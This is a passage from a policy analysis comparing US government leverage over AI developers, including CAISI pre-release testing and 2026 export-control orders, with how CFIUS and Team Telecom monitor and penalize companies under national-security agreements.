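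Meta has since agreed to the August framework and signed the Joint Commitment, but NIST has not announced a testing agreement with the company. The pressure may have worked completely if Meta is giving officials access under the framework. Otherwise, Meta has given the White House little beyond public support.

A carrier could not leave the matter so unclear, because refusing to sign an acceptable letter would put its license at risk.

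### Borrowed powers compared with a legal veto

In June, officials asked Anthropic to pause its release, and Anthropic refused. Officials then used export controls against the company. Two weeks later, they asked OpenAI to limit its own release, and OpenAI agreed. The comparison is rough, but developers probably took such a request more seriously once they had seen what could follow a refusal.

The comparison is imperfect because the two companies had very different relations with the administration. OpenAI had been working with officials on its release since before the order against Anthropic, a source told Axios. Anthropic had been in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, which designated it a "supply chain risk" in February after the company refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Officials may have had less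 patience with Anthropic because of the dispute, although the administration's allies denied that it played a role.

Borrowed powers can evidently give officials leverage for a time, but they are less dependable than Section 721. The June order covered only foreigners, and became a complete ban because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign. Greenberg Traurig has since advised companies to consider controls for checking nationality. A developer with such controls could keep serving Americans through the next order, but it would still lose its foreign customers, and its foreign engineers couldn't work on the model, so the threat would remain serious. However, officials couldn't use such an order to keep a dangerous model away from an American criminal.

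CFIUS also has milder measures, such as temporary protections or new terms. In June, the Commerce Department forced the recall of a product three days after launch. Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people had it by then. Developers fear a recall far more than a delay, so the threat of one helps officials in a crisis. But for an ordinary problem, such as a safeguard that occasionally fails, a recall is so disproportionate that a developer may not believe the threat.

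A court may also take away a borrowed power. According to the Brennan Center, a federal judge concluded that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. A developer that expects to win in court has less reason to give in, but it may do so anyway because a lawsuit can take longer than the few months in which a new model is worth the most. Anthropic disagreed with the order but turned its models off the same day.

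Negotiation is also harder when the company doesn't know what officials want. CFIUS must base its terms on an analysis of the risk from a particular deal, so the buyer can usually guess what would satisfy it. Anthropic had to work out the government's concern from a letter that gave no details. Lutnick later wrote that officials had spent two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). That aim is far broader than fixing a jailbreak, so officials can ask for more and a developer has little idea when it has done enough.

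### What a developer gains by cooperating

In the weeks before Fable's launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards. This testing did not protect Anthropic from the government's order on June 12. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, which is part of the department that issued the order, later tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. A foreign buyer that has passed review rarely faces a later order, because CFIUS's clearance settles the matter for all its member agencies.

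The settlement did not give Anthropic a safe harbor either. Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances change, even if the company keeps every promise. A carrier faces a similar risk, because Team Telecom can reopen its license when a new threat appears. But the carrier has more protection, because officials who want to shut it down must go through the FCC's procedures.

OpenAI did somewhat better than Anthropic. It went from a limited release to a public one in 13 days and never had to withdraw the model from existing customers, while Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days. Early cooperation may have spared OpenAI a more damaging interruption, but it did not get OpenAI the terms it had expected, even after a month of previews.

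The government could make cooperation more attractive by offering a safe harbor. If CAISI tested a model and found no serious problem, officials could promise not to restrict that version unless the developer had misled them or weakened the safeguards. But a user might discover a far worse jailbreak a week after release, and no responsible official could promise to ignore it. CFIUS can offer finality because the main facts it examines, such as who the buyer is and what the business holds, are mostly known when it decides.

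A promise about procedure would be more realistic. Officials could agree to give the developer written evidence and a fixed time to make repairs, and to restrict a model at once only if the danger passed an agreed level. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners that could help define that level. It would score a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do;
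- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon jailbreak would score very low on the first of these. But the companies drafting the scale would benefit from low scores, so CAISI would need to do its own scoring before the government could rely on the scale.

### Developers outside the system

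Anthropic's finding about Kimi K2.7 also shows a limit on what officials can achieve by bargaining with American companies. The government kept Fable off the market for more than two weeks, while Kimi, a Chinese model that could reportedly find the same flaws, stayed available. The order may still have reduced the risk, because Fable was the more dangerous hacking tool overall, but it did not remove the ability that prompted it from the market.

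American officials have little to offer a Chinese developer. The August framework relies on goodwill, and "China doesn't care about that," a source familiar with the discussions told Axios. The administration has considered several other measures:

- It could put Chinese developers on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organizations, which would effectively cut off American access without a license.
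- It could let American companies host Chinese models only if they guarantee the models' security and accept liability for any breach.
- It could issue an official warning that discourages people from using Chinese models.

These measures act mainly on American users. They might reduce the use of Chinese models in the United States, but none of them would get CAISI's testers into a Chinese laboratory before a release.

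Open models raise a similar problem even when an American company makes them. Officials can't recall a model once the developer publishes it, so they have to use whatever bargaining power they have before then.

The telecom cases suggest that a legal veto wouldn't fully solve this. *Stranger Pings* (2026), a report by the House Select Committee on China, found that China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom still have "extensive unregulated footprints" in the United States, despite losing or never getting Section 214 authority. A company can connect to American networks in ways that Section 214 doesn't cover. A law that required testing only for closed American models would leave a comparable gap.

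Some critics think the restrictions will make the gap worse. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that they could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that the framework's treatment of open models could help Chinese open-source companies. A delay of two or three weeks probably won't drive away many customers, because switching would mean rebuilding their software around another model. Repeated interruptions might, because a business can't rely on a supplier that may cut off access without warning.

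Foreign customers have the most reason to worry, since the June order was aimed at them. Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. If European companies switch to other models, American developers will have less foreign business to lose, and the threat of export controls will give Washington less leverage over them.

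## Whether the government checks compliance: staff, site visits and the China Telecom case

The government can use its bargaining power to get a company to sign a security agreement, but officials then have to check for years whether the company keeps its promises. By then the government has usually cleared the deal or granted the license.

### China Telecom's American subsidiary

China Telecom is one of China's three large state-owned carriers. Its American subsidiary, China Telecom Americas, had been under a loosely worded letter of commitments since 2007. In June 2020 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Threats to U.S. Networks*, a bipartisan staff report on how the government oversaw Chinese state-owned carriers. The report found that Team Telecom had visited China Telecom Americas twice in more than ten years.

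Two visits might be enough for a company with a few simple commitments, if officials also monitored its conduct in other ways. In this case, they had a specific reason to ask questions. Networks on the internet announce which addresses they can reach, and other networks mostly accept these announcements without checking them. If a carrier announces a route it shouldn't, traffic between two American cities can travel through China, where somebody could copy it. In 2018 the researchers Chris Demchak and Yuval Shavitt publicly accused China Telecom of repeatedly and deliberately diverting traffic this way. Doug Madory, an internet analyst at Oracle, confirmed that the carrier had misdirected traffic, including some from the United States, but took no position on its motives.

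The Senate investigators found that Team Telecom never asked the company about such claims. Asking would have taken little effort. Officials could have requested the company's routing records for the dates in question and had a specialist compare them with measurements that outside researchers collect. There might have been an innocent explanation, because engineers often misconfigure routes. The company might also have answered dishonestly, but a false answer would have been useful evidence too.

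One reason is that Team Telecom had few people to do this work. At the Justice Department, two attorneys and their supervisor were responsible for more than 100 agreements. They also had no written protocol for monitoring, and so no rules on how often to visit a carrier, what to inspect there, or what to do when researchers accused it of something serious.

In April 2020, days after President Trump signed Executive Order 13913, the Justice Department and other agencies asked the FCC to revoke China Telecom's authorization. They cited the growing threat from Chinese government hackers, and said the company had broken parts of the 2007 letter and given officials inaccurate information about where it stored its American records. They didn't think a stricter agreement would solve the problem, because such agreements depend on trusting the company.

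The FCC revoked the authorization in October 2021 and gave China Telecom Americas 60 days to stop providing the services covered by it. The company sued, arguing among other things that it should have had a fuller hearing. In December 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the revocation. The judges accepted the FCC's reasoning on national security and held that letting the company argue its case in writing was enough.

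Officials therefore had strong legal powers over the company throughout, but paid it little attention for most of that time. When they did ask where it kept its records, its answers became part of the case against it. Regular questions might have produced that evidence years earlier, although the departments also based their case on a threat from China that had grown since 2007.

### ComNet

The Senate investigators also criticized the oversight of ComNet, a much smaller company that sold international calling services in the United States and belonged ultimately to the Chinese state-owned conglomerate CITIC. ComNet had given Team Telecom its own letter in 2009.

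The FCC revoked the authorizations of ComNet and its direct parent, Pacific Networks, in March 2022. It concluded that the two companies had not been candid with the FCC or with Congress, and the same appeals court upheld that decision in 2023. A carrier as small as ComNet is easy to neglect, because an attorney with 50 agreements would naturally put the largest carriers first. It could go for years without anyone asking it a detailed question.

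### What the carriers kept

A company that loses its license may still have equipment in the country. In August 2026 the House Select Committee on China reported on its investigation into China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom. The three companies had declined to cooperate voluntarily, so the committee subpoenaed them and interviewed their employees. It concluded that the American subsidiaries are not truly independent of their parents in mainland China and Hong Kong. It also found that the FCC can limit what the companies sell but can't remove their equipment or end their relationships with other networks.

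The committee reported unusual internet routing that coincided with known Chinese hacking campaigns. This is weaker evidence than its findings about ownership and equipment, because matching dates don't prove that the carriers helped the hackers. The committee expressed only concern that the companies' remaining operations might assist future attacks. Still, it examined the data, whereas Team Telecom left the same kind of allegation unexamined before 2020.

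Revocation can also make monitoring harder, because officials lose their main way to make the company answer questions. The committee wants Congress to fill this gap by giving the government legal authority over equipment the carriers still have in the country. The committee would require logging and monitoring of what the equipment does until it is removed or made safe.

### Team Telecom since 2020

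Since Executive Order 13913, the Justice Department has built up its monitoring staff. By the time GAO examined Justice's work on CFIUS agreements in 2022 and 2023, the department had an office dedicated to monitoring and enforcement and was writing guidance to train its monitors. The same part of the department handles Team Telecom's agreements, so carriers probably face closer supervision than they did when two attorneys shared the work.

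It is difficult to say how much closer the monitoring has become. Section 721 requires CFIUS to report to Congress every year on how it monitors its agreements, but no statute requires the same of Team Telecom. The public has no regular count of Team Telecom's agreements, monitors or visits to compare with the Senate's figures from 2020. If the number of agreements grew as fast as the staff, each carrier could be getting about as much attention as before.

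### GAO's study of CFIUS

The public knows more about how CFIUS monitors companies, largely because of GAO's 2024 report. From September 2022 to January 2024, GAO's auditors analyzed Treasury data on agreements that were active or ended between 2000 and 2022. They also read internal guidance and interviewed officials at the Treasury and at the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and Justice, which monitor most of the agreements.

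The number of active agreements rose from about five in 2000 to almost 230 in 2022, and roughly quadrupled in the last ten of those years. Treasury officials attributed the growth to the 2007 and 2018 statutes and to more filings. Most agreements also had no end date.

The agreements also became harder to monitor. Homeland Security officials told GAO that the older ones had broad, simple language and that companies could easily meet their terms. Newer agreements contain more detailed requirements, partly to make them easier to enforce, but the added detail gives the government more to check, so monitoring them can require more staff.

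The five agencies hired more monitors between 2016 and 2022, but three of them told GAO that they still had too few people to meet demand or do more. The Defense Department wanted each case officer to handle no more than 15 agreements, but each had about 27. It also aimed to visit each company once or twice a year. An officer who met that target for 27 agreements would make 27 to 54 visits a year, while all the CFIUS agencies together made 40 in 2025.

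The Treasury thought it should generally visit companies at least once a year, but for many agreements it managed about one visit every three years. Energy Department officials said they sometimes declined to lead the monitoring of agreements in their own field and left the job to an agency with a similar interest in the deal and more staff. That agency may know less about the company's technology.

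These figures come from the agencies, which had a reason to appear overworked because they wanted money to hire staff. But the Defense Department admitted missing its own targets, and the growth in the number of agreements is documented. GAO's public report omits the number of monitors at each agency, which the Treasury considered sensitive, so outsiders can't check whether staffing grew as fast as the number of agreements.

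A staff shortage can weaken an agreement soon after the parties sign it. In the first months, the company nominates its security officer, writes its policies and hires any outside firms, and officials have to review all of this. Defense officials told GAO that agreements often give them a set period to respond, and that if they miss it they may lose the chance to reject what the company proposes. An overworked official could therefore let a weak security officer or policy through by missing the deadline.

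The agencies mostly did not let staffing decide whether they took on more agreements. Officials at three of the five said their agency would generally rather address a risk in its field, whatever its resources. This is understandable, since an official who sees a danger in a deal doesn't want to clear it without protections. But a term that officials have no time to monitor protects very little, and a 2008 executive order says the lead agency should seek to ensure it has adequate resources for monitoring.

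Money was one obstacle to hiring, and Treasury officials said that security clearances also slowed recruitment. The Defense Department had recently eased its requirements so that more people could apply, but new employees still had to go through the clearance process after they started.

The Treasury planned to roughly double its monitoring staff by the end of September 2024. It wanted to make more frequent and rigorous site visits and rely less on the outside monitors that companies pay. GAO found that the Treasury had not written down these objectives, analyzed how many people it needed, or told the other agencies about its plan. Defense officials thought the whole Committee should decide how much to rely on outside monitors.

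GAO made five recommendations, and the Treasury agreed with all of them. According to GAO's updates, three were complete by mid-2025:

- **How to decide on enforcement: open.** The Treasury had drafted a procedure by April 2025 but still needed the other agencies to agree to it.
- **When to change or end agreements: complete.** The agencies agreed to review agreements for possible termination every two years.
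- **What the Treasury's extra monitors are for: complete.** A 2024 memo sets out their objectives and a target caseload for each person.
- **Whether the Treasury has enough monitors: open.** In April 2025 it was still reassessing staffing across its investment security office.
- **How the agencies coordinate staffing: complete.** They began meeting twice a year to compare their staff with their expected needs.

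The three completed items are mostly plans and procedures, which should help officials use their time better but don't add inspectors. The Treasury can't order other agencies to hire. If the Defense Department reports at a meeting that its officers have too many agreements, nothing may change unless the department finds the money to hire more or Congress provides it.

### What happens on a site visit

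The monitoring agencies normally arrange a visit with the company and prepare an agenda. They can visit in person or by video. Officials interview staff, inspect records and follow up on earlier problems. The company's outside monitor or auditor may take part.

The agencies often bring their own specialists to site visits. Defense officials have taken Navy engineers and Army chemists, and the Energy Department can send physicists. The Defense Department used several technical experts for one visit in the semiconductor industry. After a visit, officials write up their findings and tell the company what to fix. In one case, they told a company to update a policy and its staff training.

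A company that knows the date of a site visit can tidy its records and prepare its staff. But advance notice also means the right engineers will be there and officials can ask for documents beforehand. It does little to hide a lasting technical problem, because rebuilding a badly separated network in a week would be harder than rehearsing an interview.

### Forty visits for 234 agreements

CFIUS has published its own counts for the two years since GAO's report. At the end of 2024 it was monitoring 242 agreements and sets of conditions, and its agencies had made 79 site visits that year. In 2025 it counted 234 agreements and sets of conditions and 40 visits. Assuming one visit per agreement, visiting every company once would take about three years at the 2024 pace and about six at the 2025 pace.

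| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements and conditions at the end of the year | 242 | 234 |
| Site visits during the year | 79 | 40 |
| Years needed for one visit per agreement | 3.1 | 5.9 |

At the 2024 pace, each agreement would get a visit about every three years, which Treasury officials had told GAO was less often than they wanted. The 2025 pace was half that. At that rate, an agreement signed in January 2026 might not get its first visit until late 2031 if officials worked through the list in order.

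The agencies decide which companies to visit based on the type of risk, the complexity of the agreement and the company's past conduct. Treasury officials told GAO that a complicated agreement may need several visits a year, while a simple one may need few or none. Almost half of the Defense Department's agreements in 2022 dealt with supply risks, and officials can often check compliance with such agreements without visiting a factory. Officials could therefore concentrate the 40 visits on companies that hold sensitive data, where a visit is likely to reveal more.

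The average still matters, because officials choose which companies to visit partly from what they already know. A company with a clean history gets fewer visits, but its history may be clean because nobody has checked. China Telecom Americas could have looked like such a company until 2020.

Some of the fall in 2025 happened because Congress let government funding lapse, and the Committee reported considerable staff shortages. The lapses paused review deadlines for about 120 days. Even if all those days had fallen in 2025 and officials had made no visits on any of them, keeping to the 2024 pace for the rest of the year would have produced about 53 visits, not 40. The lapses may also have reduced visits by creating a backlog, since returning staff had deadlines for reviewing the waiting deals but none for visiting old ones.

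Comparing 2025 with 2024 may also exaggerate the decline, because 2024 was an unusual peak. One low year doesn't establish a trend, and the 2026 figures will make it clearer whether the agencies are doing less or 2025 was an exception.

A count of visits also leaves out most of the routine work. Companies submit reports, although these contain only what the companies choose to disclose. The agencies meet with companies at the start to explain the terms, and they talk regularly with security officers and outside monitors, who may catch more than an official on a one-day visit. CFIUS doesn't publish annual totals for audits or monitors' reports, so outsiders can't tell whether these made up for the missing visits in 2025.

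Ending old agreements also helps. CFIUS terminated 23 in 2025 and the total fell by eight, so it must have added about 15. The total had grown for two decades before that, and newer policy discourages agreements with no end date. But the total fell by only about 3 percent, while the number of site visits fell by almost half.

Whatever the reasons, the agencies missed the targets they had set for site visits. GAO found the shortfall while staffing was growing, before the funding lapses.

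### Whether CAISI can keep up

A CFIUS agreement can require attention for decades, while a frontier model may be obsolete within a year. CAISI's workload therefore depends more on how often developers release or change their models than on how many agreements it has signed.

CAISI had completed about 40 evaluations by May 2026, about 21 months after it signed its first testing agreements. That is roughly two a month, or 23 a year. The recent pace may be higher, because an office usually works slowly while it is hiring people and building its first tests. If each of the five developers with testing agreements released one important model every three months, CAISI would have 20 to test in a year, which its average pace would just about cover.

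That leaves almost no room for anything else. CAISI would also need to retest models when developers give them new tools or loosen their safeguards. Only some of the 40 evaluations involved unreleased models, so fewer than 40 took place before release. The total doesn't distinguish a quick check of one ability from weeks of work on hacking, biology and chemistry.

CAISI began with little money. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, a year after Britain started its own program with an initial £100 million. Those budgets are now old, and CAISI can borrow experts from other agencies, much as the Defense Department takes Navy engineers on its site visits. But those agencies have their own work, and in a crisis they may need their specialists most at the same time CAISI does.

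Developers can supply some of the missing resources, such as the staff and computing power that Anthropic promised in the summer of 2026. CFIUS similarly has companies pay for outside monitors, and the two arrangements carry a similar risk. A tester who relies on the developer's engineers to run the model may find mainly what those engineers think to test for. CAISI needs enough staff of its own to design the tests and notice when an answer doesn't make sense.

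Timing is likely to be a bigger problem for CAISI than for CFIUS. Treasury officials who have too many companies to visit in one month can postpone some of the visits. CAISI can't choose launch dates, and it has to finish testing before a launch for its results to affect the launch. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released major models 17 days apart. An office with enough staff for an average month could fall behind in a month like that, when developers are competing most intensely and are least willing to wait.

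Security clearances could slow hiring. Testing in classified environments requires cleared staff who can also get the best performance out of an unfamiliar model. The Treasury struggled to bring in cleared staff even for work that requires more common skills.

More staff would not be enough without a procedure for handling outside warnings. Team Telecom never followed up the researchers' claim about China Telecom. In June 2026, if Anthropic's account is right, the administration made the opposite mistake by forcing Fable offline without giving the developer written evidence of the problem. A written protocol could have helped in both cases by establishing who receives such a report, how soon a specialist must try to reproduce the problem, and when officials must question the company.

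## Penalties for breach and the evidence that agreements prevented harm

When officials find that a company has broken its security agreement, they can fine it, make it fix the problem, or do both. CFIUS existed for 43 years before it imposed its first fine, in 2018. Seven of the nine penalties it has described publicly date from 2023 and 2024.

### The nine published penalties

CFIUS lists its penalties on an enforcement page that it opened in August 2024. As of July 2026, the list had no entry later than 2024.

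| Year | Penalty | What the company did | Effect that CFIUS described |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $1 million | Repeatedly broke its agreement, including by failing to set up security policies and send adequate reports | None published |
| 2019 | $750,000 | Broke an interim order by failing to restrict and monitor access to protected data | None published |
| 2023 | $100,000 | Missed the deadline for ending a foreign buyer's stake | The risk lasted longer |
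| 2023 | $200,000 | Missed a similar deadline in a separate case | The risk lasted longer |
| 2023 | $990,000 | Twice failed to keep a statement about its foreign ownership on its website | Customers may not have known who owned the company, which possibly put their data at risk |
| 2024 | $1.25 million | Gave CFIUS five material misstatements, including forged documents and signatures | CFIUS could not assess the deal's risk properly |
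| 2024 | $8.5 million | Lost all its independent directors when its majority shareholders arranged their removal | The risk increased |
| 2024 | $18 million | Failed, with other parties, to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary | The foreign buyer could have gained access to the assets |
| 2024 | $60 million | T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and reported some incidents late | Actual harm to national security |

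The fines total about $91 million, and T-Mobile's makes up two-thirds of that. CFIUS may waive part of the $18 million fine if the companies complete their corrective measures, which include selling the foreign buyer's interest in the subsidiary.

Most of these breaches were easy to check. Anyone could see whether a website named the foreign owner, and officials needed only the date to know that a company had missed a deadline. Only the 2019 and T-Mobile cases depended on who had gained access to data. Companies may break the simple terms more often, or officials may find those breaches easier to prove.

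The $8.5 million case shows how an owner can stop the people the government relies on inside a company from doing their work. When the independent directors left, the company had no security director or working security committee to carry out the oversight that the agreement assigned to them. The settlement also ended an investigation into whether the company had transferred intellectual property to third parties.

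CFIUS's published list of penalties is incomplete. CFIUS counted four penalties in its annual report for 2023, according to the law firm White & Case, but its enforcement page shows three. The fourth may be the T-Mobile case, because CFIUS sent the company its first penalty notice that year. For 2024, CFIUS reported five penalties, but the page describes four. At least one company therefore paid a penalty for a breach that CFIUS has not described publicly.

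### T-Mobile

T-Mobile, which is majority-owned by Germany's Deutsche Telekom, signed its security agreement with CFIUS in 2018 in connection with its planned merger with Sprint, a rival phone company. The $23 billion merger closed in 2020, and T-Mobile began combining the two companies' systems.

CFIUS found that T-Mobile did too little between August 2020 and June 2021 to stop unauthorized access to sensitive data. The company also failed to report some incidents promptly, which delayed the Committee's efforts to investigate and limit any damage. CFIUS issued a notice of penalty in 2023 and resolved the case in 2024 for $60 million. It announced the fine that August and, according to Bloomberg (2024), named a penalized company for the first time. T-Mobile had already disclosed its security agreement, which gave CFIUS more freedom to discuss it.

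T-Mobile described a much less alarming event. In a statement carried by TechRadar's *T-Mobile fined $60 million over unauthorized data access*, it blamed technical problems during the merger of the two systems, which it said had affected a small number of the hundreds of thousands of information requests it processes for law enforcement each year. According to T-Mobile, the "unauthorized access" was information going to the wrong law enforcement agency. The company said there was no intruder, the data never left the law enforcement community, and it reported the issue in a timely manner.

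CFIUS and T-Mobile disagree about the reporting, and neither has published the dates that would settle the dispute. They may agree about the access itself. CFIUS concluded that the violations harmed national security but did not explain how. Sending records to the wrong agency could do harm if, for example, a local police department learned that federal agents were investigating one of its officers. But if T-Mobile's account is right, the incident had little to do with its German owner, and an agreement meant to control a foreign owner caught an ordinary American engineering mistake.

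The penalty came at least two and a half years after the last violation and more than three years after the first. The late reports explain some of the delay. CFIUS also has to investigate before it sends a notice, and the company can then contest the penalty. The current rules give the company 20 business days to respond and CFIUS another 20 to decide, though both periods can be longer.

### How large a fine can be

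The Treasury's November 2024 rule (Federal Register, 2024) also raised the maximum fines. Section 721 sets no dollar limit. The old maximum of $250,000 came from regulations more than 15 years old, and the Treasury had never adjusted it.

The maximum penalty for false statements to CFIUS rose from $250,000 to $5 million per violation. The company that submitted forged documents paid $1.25 million, the old maximum for each of its five misstatements. According to White & Case's *CFIUS Announces Enforcement Updates, Including Details on Large Penalty Assessments*, the same conduct could cost $25 million under the new limit.

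The change is less dramatic for a broken security agreement. The old maximum was $250,000 or the value of the deal, whichever was greater, so CFIUS could already impose enormous fines after a large purchase. T-Mobile's fine was about a quarter of one percent of the value of the Sprint deal. For agreements signed on or after December 26, 2024, the maximum for each violation is the greatest of four amounts:

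- $5 million;
- the value of the violator's stake in the American business at the time of the deal;
- the value of that stake at the time of the violation;
- the value of the deal.

The third amount matters when a small company grows. Suppose a foreign investor pays $3 million for a stake in a firm that makes encryption software. Five years later, when the stake is worth $200 million, the investor breaks the agreement by copying the source code. The new rule raises the maximum fine from $3 million, which the investor might regard as a reasonable price for the code, to $200 million.

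The Treasury said that monitoring more than 200 agreements had convinced it that a higher maximum penalty would deter violations better. One commenter on the draft rule replied that most breaches come from human error or misunderstanding the terms. If so, larger fines may make companies train their staff better, but clearer wording would probably help more. Another commenter suggested keeping a record of how the parties interpret each agreement after signing, because the officials who enforce it may not be the ones who negotiated it.

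The new penalty limits will take years to apply to most companies with agreements, because an existing agreement keeps the penalty rules that applied when the parties signed it. CFIUS added only about 15 agreements in 2025, so the old limit still covers more than nine in ten of those it monitors. For agreements that predate October 11, 2018, CFIUS can fine a company only if it broke the terms intentionally or through gross negligence.

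Companies also have trouble predicting how much they would be fined. CFIUS names the factors that can raise or lower a fine, such as whether the company reported the violation voluntarily. But Dechert's *Read All About It* (2024) points out that CFIUS does not publish how much each factor changes the fine.

### Breaches that lead to no fine

CFIUS disclosed no fines in its annual report for 2025. The law requires the report to describe any action to impose penalties, so CFIUS probably imposed none. In both its 2024 and 2025 reports, it noted that "many instances of noncompliance do not result in a penalty."

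Officials can send a letter instead of imposing a penalty. The letter formally finds a violation and either closes the matter or asks for more information. Officials generally do this when a first violation was accidental and limited and had little potential to harm national security. A company is more likely to get a letter if it reported the problem voluntarily and fixed it quickly. If it breaks the rules again, CFIUS can count the earlier letter against it.

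Some of the violations that ended this way sound serious. One company failed to keep protected information on a separate network, another failed to prevent unauthorized access to restricted intellectual property, and a third transferred assets to a foreign-controlled company in violation of a CFIUS order. The facts may have justified leniency, but CFIUS publishes neither the details nor the number of letters, so outsiders can't compare these cases with the ones that led to fines.

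This approach has some advantages, since officials depend on companies to report their own mistakes, and a company that expects a fine for every mistake has a reason to hide them. But companies may spend too little on preventing mistakes if they expect only a letter. Davis Polk's *CFIUS Imposes $1 Million Civil Monetary Penalty for Breach of Mitigation Agreement* noted that the Committee had traditionally relied on changing companies' behavior and on outside verification. The Committee departed from that practice when it imposed fines in 2023 and 2024, and it is too early to say whether it returned to it in 2025.

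Penalties may have fallen from five to none because companies complied better after seeing T-Mobile penalized. Officials also made half as many site visits in 2025 as in 2024, so they may have found fewer violations. Cases can take years, so some breaches from 2025 may still lead to fines.

CFIUS has stronger remedies than a fine. It can withdraw a deal's safe harbor and start a new review, require a company to file its future deals for up to five years, or ask a court for an order. The Jupiter Systems case shows how slow the strongest remedy can be. Jupiter makes display technology, and its customers included the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. Suirui, a Chinese group, bought the company in 2020, and CFIUS began its review four years later.

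In July 2025, President Trump ordered Jupiter's buyers to sell the company. They had 120 days, received two extensions and still owned it when the final deadline passed on February 3, 2026. The Justice Department sued six days later, by which time the buyers had owned Jupiter for more than five years. According to Gibson Dunn's *DOJ Takes Unprecedented Action to Enforce CFIUS Divestment Order* (2026), the department asked the court to transfer Jupiter's shares to an independent party until the sale.

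### Enforcement through the FCC

When a carrier breaks the terms of its letter, for instance by not sending its equipment list, Team Telecom can ask it to comply and, if it refuses, turn to the FCC.

Some of the carriers that lost their licenses this way were barely in business. The FCC terminated the Section 214 authorizations of two small carriers, Wypoint Telecom in 2015 and WX Communications in 2019, after they stopped meeting their commitments and stopped answering the government. A company that no longer sells phone service loses little with its license, so these cases are a poor guide to what would happen to a large carrier with paying customers. China Telecom's American subsidiary was a working carrier when the FCC revoked its authorization in 2021, but its breaches were only part of the case against it.

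A fine would suit most breaches better than revoking a license, which also cuts off the carrier's customers. The FCC can obtain large sums over poor security. In 2024 it reached a $31.5 million settlement with T-Mobile over data breaches between 2021 and 2023, as reported in Tech.co's *T-Mobile Settles $30 Million Data Protection and Cybersecurity Complaint* (2024). Half was a penalty, and T-Mobile had to spend the other half on cybersecurity. However, that settlement did not concern a security agreement. Team Telecom has no public list of penalties like the one CFIUS keeps, so finding out how often carriers are penalized for breaking their letters requires searching the FCC's orders case by case.

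### Compliance and prevented harm

A company can comply fully with its agreement even if the agreement prevents no harm. Suppose the Ohio company follows its terms for ten years and no foreign intelligence service obtains the medical records. The agreement's access controls may have stopped a theft. But the buyer's home government may never have wanted the records, or the company's ordinary security may have been enough to keep spies out. Inspectors would see the same clean logs in all three cases.

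Harm can also occur without a breach. An approved employee could memorize a patient's diagnosis and pass it on even if every control worked as the agreement required. And a breach can be harmless, as when a company files a report a week late.

Compliance with some terms is better evidence of prevented harm than compliance with others. If a buyer promises to keep making an aircraft part and the part keeps arriving, the government has what it wanted, although the buyer might have kept selling the part anyway. If a foreign owner completes a required sale, it no longer controls the business. Terms meant to prevent spying are much harder to judge, because successful spying leaves little trace.

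CFIUS reported actual harm in only one of the nine published cases, T-Mobile's. That could mean officials usually catch breaches before much damage occurs, or that nobody can tell whether a foreign government exploited them.

CFIUS publishes very little that would help outsiders decide whether its agreements prevented harm. Section 721 requires it to give Congress a general assessment of how well companies comply. In the 2025 report, CFIUS explained that monitoring agencies assess breaches and work with companies to correct them, but it did not state how many breaches the agencies found or what share of companies kept their agreements.

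### Why the effect is hard to measure

Some of this secrecy is unavoidable. The law requires CFIUS to keep companies' information confidential, including the fact that they filed. If a monitor caught a foreign agent copying files, publishing the details might show other agents how to avoid detection. The 2025 report omits the intelligence agencies' view on whether foreign countries are coordinating purchases of American technology companies, because that view is classified. Congress receives a classified version, so some members may know of successes and failures that the public doesn't.

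Better data wouldn't fully solve the problem, because officials don't choose companies for agreements at random. They adopted conditions for about 12 percent of notices in 2025, the same share as in 2024, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026). Most of the other deals seemed safe enough to clear without conditions, while some of the most dangerous ended in prohibition or abandonment. Companies with agreements might therefore suffer more thefts than companies without them just because they have more valuable secrets, or fewer because officials have already turned away the worst buyers.

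Measuring the effect properly would require attaching agreements to similar deals at random, which no responsible official would allow because it would leave known risks unaddressed. Following companies after their agreements end would be more practical. CFIUS terminated 25 agreements and sets of conditions in 2024 and 23 in 2025. But if officials end agreements mostly where the danger has passed, a lack of later incidents wouldn't show that the agreements had been unnecessary.

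China Telecom's American subsidiary had a letter of commitments from 2007 and China Unicom's never had one, but the FCC eventually revoked both companies' authorizations. The letter gave officials some specific breaches to cite, but it did not make them comfortable letting the company keep operating. The comparison is rough, and because officials hardly monitored compliance with the letter, it doesn't show how a well-supervised agreement would have worked.

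CFIUS could publish more without naming companies, including how many breaches it finds each year, how long they lasted, and whether the company, an outside monitor or a government inspector discovered them. Officials would have good reason to trust the system if companies reported most breaches within days, but the low number of fines would look much less reassuring if inspectors found most breaches years later. These figures would show how quickly the government learns that a protection has failed, though not how many thefts the agreements prevented.

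### Sanctions for breaking an AI testing agreement

The published descriptions of CAISI's testing agreements mention no penalty for breach. If a developer promised to hand over a model two weeks before launch but did so the day after, CAISI could complain or end the agreement. Ending it would also hurt CAISI, because its testers would lose access to the developer's next model.

The government might be able to sue if the agreement is a binding contract. The 2024 agreements were memoranda of understanding, which often aren't binding. Even with a binding contract, a court would normally make the developer pay for the government's loss, and the loss from a late test is hard to value. The parties could agree on a sum beforehand, but American courts generally refuse to enforce a sum meant to punish. CFIUS doesn't have this problem because Congress authorized it to impose fines.

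A developer would take a bigger legal risk by deceiving testers than by refusing to be tested. Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly lie to a government agency about something material, whether or not a testing agreement exists. Prosecutors could therefore bring a case against a developer that gave CAISI a weakened model and described it as the version it was about to launch, while a developer that gave CAISI nothing would at most have broken a promise.

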